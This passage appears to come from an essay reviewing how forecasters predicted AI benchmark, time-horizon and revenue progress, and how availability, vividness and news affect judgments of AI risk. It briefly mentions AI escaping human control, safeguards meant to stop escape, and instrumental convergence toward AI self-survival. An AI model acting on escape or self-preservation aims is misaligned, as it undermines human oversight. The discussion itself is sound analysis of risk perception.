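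Both groups expected too much progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

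Experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

### Why predicting no change worked so well

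The institute also scored two simple rules, one predicting that everything will stay as it is and the other that current trends will continue. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The institute says this is because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

This counts against the view that forecasters generally expect too little change. Suppose a price rises by $10. The no-change rule misses by $10, so any forecast of a rise between $0 and $20 is closer. Forecasters who get the direction right but expect too little change therefore always beat the rule. Forecasters do worse than the rule only if they get the direction wrong or predict more than twice the actual change. If most forecasters had underestimated change on most questions, the rule should have done worse than they did.

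The argument isn't conclusive, because individual forecasts also scatter. Suppose half the forecasters expect the price to fall by $6 and half expect it to rise by $18. They miss by $12 on average, which is worse than the rule, even though their average forecast, a rise of $6, is too low. Combining forecasts cancels much of this scatter. The median forecast in the XPT was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. Forecasters could therefore still have a small general bias towards no change, but a large one is hard to reconcile with these results.

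The rule's success with unlikely events is also less impressive than it seems. If a forecaster gives each of 20 disasters a 5% chance and none happens, the forecaster's Brier scores add up to 0.05, and the rule does slightly better with a perfect 0. If one disaster happens, the rule does worse, with a total of 1 to the forecaster's 0.95. The rule would have been right about human extinction in every year of history, but that is no reason to trust it about existential risk.

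The rule must also have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot. The XPT results are more consistent with forecasters being too cautious about AI and too hopeful about green technology than with a general tendency to expect too little change.

### Forecasts for 2025 by people who expected rapid progress

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the coming year. It recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through X and its own newsletter, so they weren't typical of the public or even of AI researchers. According to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

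The table's last column shows the predicted change as a percentage of the actual change. At 100%, the median forecast was exactly right, and between 0% and 200%, it was more accurate than the no-change rule.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of change predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; expert level is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
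| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 886% |

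The forecasters did well on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but expected too little progress on Cybench and OSWorld and too much on SWE-bench Verified. Their forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was very ambitious, because all the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems.

The reasons people gave help explain the misses. On Cybench, some didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24% while people were still submitting forecasts. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before that, and about 10% above it afterwards.

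People also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. These ratings are more closely related to AI risk than a mathematics score is, but they also depend on how OpenAI applies its own rules. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance to a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% to the same rise in models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% to a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time. On the last question, many forecasters reasoned correctly that models would struggle to invent a new kind of threat. But they underestimated the chance that models could help people with only basic training create a known one, which OpenAI's definition also covered.

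Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, which means people were slightly too unsure. For revenue, only 58% did, which means many people were too sure. Underestimating change is a less serious problem when the forecaster gives a suitably wide range than when they are sure of the low number.

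### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the best score for 2026 will be at least what the median expert expected for the end of 2030.

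The jump was smaller than it sounds. A reader commented under the article that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. Together, the four best earlier models had solved three, though none had solved all three alone, so GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI could already do. The experts were still wrong about the best single model, which is what they had been asked to forecast.

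In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Its scale puts credit cards at level 7, a technology of the decade, and electricity at level 8, a technology of the century. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

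Two surveys are too few to show whether forecasters expect too little change. A single upward revision may be a sensible response to news. A long series of them would be more suspicious, because people who can predict that they will be more impressed next year should raise their forecasts now.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster change than other groups do. In another LEAP survey, their median forecast was that AI would beat top human forecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that many of them also thought such a win would mean little, because the human baseline dates from 2024, many questions are about data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and so many AI systems take part that one could win by chance. They raised these doubts before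 any AI system had beaten the top forecasters, so they aren't moving the goalposts.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. For each model it fits a curve like this, where *t* is the time a person needs and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

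$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work alone. AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than people.

In March 2025 Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) estimated that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that this had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table compares the 2026 results with what simple rules would have predicted from the March 2025 figures.

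| Rule applied in March 2025 | Predicted horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 50 minutes |
| A straight line from 2019 | About an hour |
| Doubling every seven months | About 6 hours |
| Doubling every four months | About 27 hours |

A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of more than 30, and one that extrapolated the long-run trend would have been off by a factor of more than four. The comparison is rough because METR measured the newer models on a new set of harder tasks.

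People who follow these figures closely have predicted both too little progress and too much. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast than to the revised one. The new tasks may explain part of the gap, but Cotra may also have overreacted to one impressive model, as the AI Digest forecasters did to o3.

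An earlier expectation of very fast progress also proved wrong. ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had seemed to be fairly good arguments that the horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The time-horizon measurements also have problems. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2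 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth since March 2025 started above 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain why it was faster than the seven-month rule.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate something that grows by multiplying, usually because people add instead. If a 3-hour horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 192 hours after two years. Someone who sees it gain 3 hours in the first four months and assumes it will keep gaining 3 hours every four months expects it to reach 21 hours.

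Exponential growth bias could look like an expectation of no change, but the remedy would be different, because a person with this bias does expect change and gets the arithmetic wrong. The bias might help explain underestimates of METR's time horizons, which METR found fit an exponential curve much better than a straight line. It is not an obvious explanation for the XPT results on MATH and MMLU, because scores on those benchmarks can't keep multiplying when the maximum is 100%.

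It doesn't explain the revenue forecasts either. Many people in the AI Digest survey expected revenue to double or triple in a year. They started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew 4.8 times, to $30.4 billion, and tripling the true figure would have given only $19.2 billion. These forecasters correctly assumed exponential growth but set the rate too low. Cotra also extrapolated an exponential trend.

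The LEAP panel's forecasts of time horizons may be a better example of expecting too little change. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% reliability, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%, was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies the old trend of doubling every seven months. At that rate the horizon would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. Even a straight line through the same two points would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2028. Yet the median expert forecast 8 hours for 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028, close to a straight-line projection from their own figures, and the public's was 2037.

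So the experts' date was later than even linear extrapolation would give. They may have expected progress to slow, or never compared their two answers. The two medians may also come from different people. The short-term forecast soon looked too low. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

### Base rates and correlated questions

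A forecaster can underestimate AI without reasoning badly. Superforecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and most promised breakthroughs arrive late or never. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of ten breakthroughs in unrelated fields, and one of them happens. The forecasts matched the overall result, but anyone who looked only at the field with the breakthrough would think the forecaster had badly underestimated it.

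The XPT results partly follow this pattern. Superforecasters' caution made their AI forecasts much less accurate, but it also made their forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture more accurate than the experts'.

Base rates are a weaker justification for low forecasts after repeated misses, because the record of past forecasts is also a base rate. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published its findings that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Two months later, the LEAP experts gave their low forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro. Someone who knew of the earlier misses had good reason to raise their first guess about an AI benchmark. But raising every such guess would have been a mistake, since the AI Digest forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

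Several misses may also have a single cause. If the superforecasters' four AI probabilities had been right and the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been

$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.00003$$

or about 1 in 32,000. For the experts it would have been about 1 in 500. But the outcomes were far from independent, because better language models raise scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading all at once. If the four outcomes were so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the rest, the chance of all four would be 2.3% for superforecasters, or 1 in 43, and 8.6% for experts, or 1 in 12. The truth lies somewhere between these extremes. The four questions are good evidence that forecasters underestimated language models after 2022, but much weaker evidence of a lasting habit.

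The later surveys help because they cover different years and mostly different tests. In them, forecasters underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it, but those who had followed AI most closely made fairly small errors on most benchmarks.

### Benchmarks and real work

Forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores could still be right about AI's effects, if benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and vague goals. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because answers are easy to check automatically.

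METR has begun to test less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, the best evaluation designs improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

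OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on its own researchers' use of AI agents. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company figures with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

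Naam concludes that forecasters should rely on the companies' data instead. The gap is important, but its size depends heavily on the 80% standard. If a quarter of an office's requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, even a perfect assistant succeeds only 75% of the time and has no 80% horizon. At a success rate near 50%, the gap looks much smaller, roughly a factor of ten. The horizon is then a few hours on OpenAI's research tasks and 27 hours on METR's.

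A forecaster who gave a low probability to a benchmark score was wrong about that score, even if it means little for real work. Someone who says afterwards that only practical effects count is moving the goalposts, unless they also forecast practical effects at the time. The AI Digest forecasters did, and they predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn, but greatly overestimated public concern.

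In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. A hospital may need years to rewrite its procedures, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes, even if a model that can read its scans already exists. On this view, someone can forecast a big jump in benchmark scores and little change in hospitals without contradicting themselves.

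The revenue figures count somewhat against this argument, because customers started paying for AI much faster than even enthusiasts expected. But buying a tool is easier than reorganising work around it, so revenue may grow much faster than AI's other effects. The argument also applies less to some dangers than others. A hospital has to change before AI can improve its care, but a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's computers without waiting for any institution to change. Slow institutions could even increase the risk if defences change more slowly than attacks.

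### Short-run accuracy and existential risk

If the most accurate forecasters agreed about existential risk, other people could adopt their estimate. To check whether they do, the Forecasting Research Institute divided XPT participants into four groups by how accurately they had predicted the following three years, then compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

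Thirty-eight questions, many of them about unlikely events or slow trends, measure each person's skill only roughly, which makes any real link between skill and risk estimates harder to detect. This result therefore doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for judging existential risk.

The AI Digest survey had a similar result for AI timelines. People who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark scores about as well as people who expected this to happen later. Two people can agree on next year's scores but disagree about what those scores will lead to, and most disagreement about existential risk is of this kind.

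The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer will test their views on how fast AI advances, but it won't settle how dangerous such a system would be.

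## Experiments and surveys on availability: news, fiction and missing precedents

Researchers can compare people's beliefs about what is likely to kill them with government counts of deaths by cause. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues did this for 41 causes of death in the United States in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). Their study became the standard evidence that news coverage distorts people's sense of danger, though later studies in other countries have cast doubt on that conclusion.

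### Causes of death

In one experiment, people looked at pairs of causes of death, such as measles and tornadoes, and said which killed more Americans each year and how many times more. In another, 74 people in Oregon estimated the number of deaths from each cause. As a guide, the researchers told one group that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and told the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The first group gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, probably because of anchoring. The table shows the first group's average estimates and how many deaths from each cause the local newspaper reported on 184 days in 1975.

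| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 0 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 715 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| All diseases | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 111 |

People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which actually killed 15 times as many. They also consistently misjudged particular causes. They underestimated homicide, as they did most common causes, but their estimate was about twice as high as expected from their other answers for a cause that common. Their estimate for diabetes was only about a third as high as expected.

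Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspaper coverage distorted people's estimates of how many deaths each cause was responsible for. Homicide killed fewer people than suicide, but the local paper reported nearly ten times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, and it reported none from diabetes. The number of deaths the paper reported from a cause predicted people's errors about that cause better than any other single measure, including how many victims they knew. According to Yudkowsky, a follow-up by Combs and Slovic found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 between such errors and selective reporting in two newspapers.

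These correlations don't prove that newspapers caused the errors, because editors may give more space to deaths that readers already find frightening. Coverage also can't explain every error. People thought botulism killed hundreds of Americans a year, though the Oregon paper reported no deaths from it.

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles for studies that had repeated both the estimates and the measurement of media coverage from the original American study. He found two, one with 45 people in Germany and one with 85 in Switzerland. In all three countries, the media gave dramatic deaths more prominence than their numbers justified, but only in the American study did people overestimate dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones. When Pachur combined the three studies, the data favored no such difference in people's estimates by about seven to one.

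The better predictor of people's estimates was how many deaths of each kind they could recall among people they knew. People may therefore judge by examples, in line with the availability heuristic, but give little weight to examples from the news. Pachur compared only how people ranked the causes, so he could have missed errors in the size of their estimates that left the ranking unchanged. He also points out that the media may affect how much people worry, even if they don't affect estimates of how many people die.

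This makes it hard to predict how news affects people's judgments of AI risk. Hardly anyone has a relative who died in an AI catastrophe, so people who judge risks by what has happened to those they know might put the risk near zero. Or they might rely on news and films because they have no better evidence.

### Ease of recall or what people recall

In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people heard a list of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and most said it contained more men. The famous names were easier to recall, but people also recalled about 50% more of them than of the less famous names. They could have judged by how easily the names came to mind or by how many they remembered. The second explanation would make the availability heuristic rather trivial, because people always have to judge from what comes to mind.

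In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) tried to separate the effect of what people recall from the effect of how easily they recall it. They asked 40 women at a German university to describe either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Most people can think of 6 examples easily but struggle to find 12. If only the content matters, recalling 12 examples of assertiveness should make someone feel more assertive than recalling 6, but if ease matters, the struggle to find 12 should make them feel less assertive.

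| Examples recalled | Rating after assertive examples | Rating after unassertive examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, followed ease. The result narrowly missed statistical significance, but the same pattern was significant in a second experiment with 158 students.

Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 of the studies that followed and found a medium-sized effect. In the standard version of the experiment, the feeling of ease accounted for about a third to a half of the effect. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that successful studies were more likely to be published, and estimated that correcting for it could shrink the effect by up to a third.

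Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that this correction was far too small. The combined estimate depended heavily on seven results from groups of fewer than ten people, six of which came from one dissertation on children. Giving larger studies more weight brought the corrected effect close to zero. In a new set of 128 published tests, 83% were significant, but the blog estimated that the figure would have been only about 8% if researchers had published every test they ran.

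Large replications have also failed, including one by Yeager and colleagues with 1,323 participants. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, repeated the assertiveness experiment with 661 people and found no effect on participants' ratings. They also ran three studies of eyewitness confidence. In three of these four studies, people found the longer task harder, but this didn't change their judgements.

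The theory may still hold for some topics. Replication Index found stronger results in experiments on how expensive people thought a shop was, and suggests ease might matter more when people have little stable knowledge to draw on. Most people know their own character much better than a shop's prices, and their knowledge of AI risk is probably closer to the latter. A researcher could ask people to list either 3 or 12 ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe, then ask how likely such a catastrophe is. Those who struggled to list 12 should give a lower probability than those who listed 3 if people judge by ease, and a higher one if they judge by the content of their lists.

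### No precedent but many films

Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody can recall one, and he draws on studies of floods. People who lived on flood plains treated the worst flood they remembered as about the worst that could happen. Dams and levees prevented the frequent small floods, which apparently gave people a false sense of security, and they took fewer precautions. Each remaining flood then did so much more damage that the average yearly damage rose.

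People may make the same mistake about AI. If a chatbot's worst known failures are wrong answers and offensive remarks, its users may assume those are the worst AI can do. Fixing these small failures could make matters worse, because an AI system that almost never misbehaves gives people little reason to prepare for a serious failure.

The opposite prediction is based on the vividness of stories about AI. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots will see AI as more dangerous, and someone who has watched one that portrays AI favourably will see it as less so. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar point about books on superintelligence. The academic said that their wonderful stories make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

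Both predictions could be right about different dangers. People may overestimate the chance of a robot army, which they have seen in many films, and underestimate the chance of a slow loss of control over institutions, which is harder to make into an exciting film. Both predictions could also be right about the same danger. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 10%, people who have never thought about it say 2%, and a film raises their answer to 6%. Their estimate is now closer to the true risk, even though fiction is not evidence of that risk.

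An experiment that Yudkowsky describes suggests how much a vivid detail can matter even when people have learned nothing new. Johnson and colleagues asked business students about to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. One group was asked about insurance for the flight home, another about both flights, and a third about the entire trip.

| Cover offered | Average amount students would pay |
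|---|---|
| Flight home | $17.19 |
| Both flights | $13.90 |
| Entire trip | $7.44 |

The policy for the entire trip covered everything the other two did, so it should have been worth the most. A likely explanation is that an attack on a particular plane is easier to picture than an attack at some point on a journey. By the same logic, people might pay more to prevent a rogue AI from seizing a nuclear base than to prevent AI catastrophes in general. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the US government was defending particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" at the expense of emergency services that could help in any disaster.

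Details can also reassure people too much. A company might describe five safeguards that would stop its AI from escaping, and each one makes the account more convincing. But if the argument for safety needs all five to work, and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all five work is only 59%.

Experiments that show people a film about AI and then ask for the probability of a catastrophe are hard to find. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a British survey in which a quarter of respondents associated AI mainly with robots. That association may well come from films, but the survey can't show whether it changes how likely they think a catastrophe is.

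### Repetition and availability cascades

An availability cascade is a chain reaction in which people repeat a claim, the repetition makes it easier to recall and therefore more believable, and the new believers repeat it in turn. Journalists can speed this up by covering what their readers are already talking about, and people with doubts may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. Roy-Stang and Davies use the term more narrowly, as another name for the illusory truth effect, in which a person comes to believe a statement after hearing or reading it several times, even if it contradicts what they knew. Unlike a cascade, this effect can occur in one person without the claim spreading through a group.

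It makes sense to believe a claim more after hearing it from several people if they reached it independently. Suppose someone thinks the odds are 1 to 10 that an AI model is dangerous, and that a tester is twice as likely to give a warning if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. One warning raises the odds to 2 to 10, a probability of 17%. Warnings from five testers who each ran their own tests would raise them to 32 to 10, or 76%. But if five newspapers repeat one tester's warning, the probability should stay at 17%. A reader who counts the articles, or goes by how familiar the claim has become, will end up far too confident.

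This mistake is easy to make in debates about AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, mention a frequently cited survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction. People learn what the researchers thought the first time they hear this result, and learn nothing more when they hear it again. They also learn nothing new when a company repeats its announcement that its model is safe.

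*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that news coverage of AI focused more on danger and risk after ChatGPT's release, and that journalists more often referred to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what they were. Such phrases could make danger feel familiar while telling readers almost nothing about it. But a study of three decades of *New York Times* articles, summarised by Brauner and colleagues, found that coverage of AI was generally more positive than negative, so for a long time repeated coverage may have encouraged optimism.

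Brauner and colleagues also describe a Chinese study in which people who used the media more saw greater benefits in AI but viewed its risks no differently. Favourable coverage may have persuaded them, or people who already liked AI may have read more about it. To find out, researchers have to run experiments in which they assign the coverage each person sees.

### Headlines about existential risk

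Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain, to test a common complaint that talk of an AI doomsday distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Price criticised *Nature* for making this complaint. Availability gives some reason to expect such distraction, because a vivid story about extinction might push duller problems such as biased software out of people's minds.

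Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI.

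The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 points (about 6% of the scale's length) in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, they rose by 0.31 points (about 3%), which was not significant after correction for the large number of tests.

Headlines about existential risk did not consistently distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms slightly lower, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction, and the third experiment found no such effect. The existential headlines also did not make immediate harms seem less likely. Whatever people had read, they thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms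 than existential ones.

It is less clear whether the headlines changed anyone's estimate of probability. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" something, so a person could raise their answer because they now thought a disaster was possible, without thinking it more probable. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the clearest effects they report for existential risk are still on capability.

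The change could also reflect new information. Some readers first learn of the danger from a headline describing how AI might escape human control, and they would be right to take it into account. To isolate the effect of vividness, another group would have to read the same claims in dry language. A longer delay before the questions would also help, because people can easily recall even a dull headline they read a minute ago.

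### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the subject for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after.

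About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could jump by 20 points if only a few people near the middle moved up one range. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

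| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The less people had heard about the subject, the more they tended to raise their estimates. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing. The fall in experts' estimates comes from only two people, so it could easily be due to chance. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

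People who already knew the arguments moved least, which is what should happen if the event worked by giving people new arguments. But a gripping talk might also have less effect on people who have heard similar talks before, and experts may hold firmer views in general. The pattern therefore fits new information slightly better than vividness, but it doesn't rule vividness out.

It is harder to explain why, before the event, people familiar with the arguments gave roughly the same estimates as newcomers. If hearing the arguments raised people's estimates permanently, those who had heard them before should have started higher. Perhaps the effect wears off, or perhaps those people had also heard more of the replies. Newcomers who spend an evening on a book with this title may also be unusually worried already. Asking everyone again a month later would have shown whether the change lasted.

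The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change the event caused. Some people may have answered differently just because they had thought about the question for an hour, or because they felt they were supposed to be persuaded. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, though the survey was anonymous. A fairer test would have signed up more people than the hall could seat, chosen who attended by lottery, and surveyed both groups at the same two times.

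The audience was also far from typical. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The gap is likely due mainly to who attended, although the Harvard question also assumed that companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably pushed answers up.

### Separating vividness from information

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had 111 AI experts read randomly assigned texts and asked them before and after whether they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. One text was by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, another was an older warning about several technologies, and a third was a scenario that Field chose for being vivid and emotional. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, served as a baseline because it didn't mention extinction.

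Measuring people's views before and after they read, with a baseline text, fixes the main weakness of the Harvard study. But the texts differ in their arguments and authors as well as their vividness. If the vivid scenario changed people's views most, it might have been because it contained the best argument. With 111 experts, each text would also have had only about 28 readers.

Field's survey found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, such as instrumental convergence. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Learning about these ideas may raise concern, but it could equally be that concerned people read more about the subject. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample from a single fellowship programme, which may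 also have affected the result.

A cleaner experiment would tell everyone the relevant facts first. Suppose all participants read that AI systems caused 40 serious accidents last year. Half then read a gripping account of one accident, with names and a photograph, and half read a dry summary of the same accident. Neither version adds information about how common accidents are, so if the first group gives a higher probability of an accident next year, vividness is the likely reason. Adding a third group that never learned about the 40 accidents would show how much the facts themselves changed people's estimates.

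| What people read | Invented average estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| The number of accidents and a dry summary | 16% |
| The number of accidents and a gripping account | 21% |

In this example, information accounts for six points and vividness for five. Stories tend to contain extra information, such as how one small fault led to another, so the dry summary would have to include the same chain of events. The researcher would also have to check that both groups remembered it.

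A test using fiction is even simpler. Since a film is hardly evidence, viewers who raise their estimates of AI risk after watching one are probably making a mistake, unless it showed them a possibility they had overlooked. The researcher could control for this by describing the same possibility in one sentence to people who don't see the film.

Real AI accidents are harder to study because researchers can't assign them at random. A poll taken only after a well-known accident can't show what the accident changed, and a change between polls taken before and after may be due to something else that happened in between. Suppose the share of people who expect an AI disaster rises from 30% to 40% among those who heard about the accident and from 20% to 26% among those who didn't. The first group was already more worried, so comparing the two groups only afterwards would exaggerate the accident's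 effect. The difference between the two increases, 4 points, is a better estimate as long as nothing else affected the groups differently.

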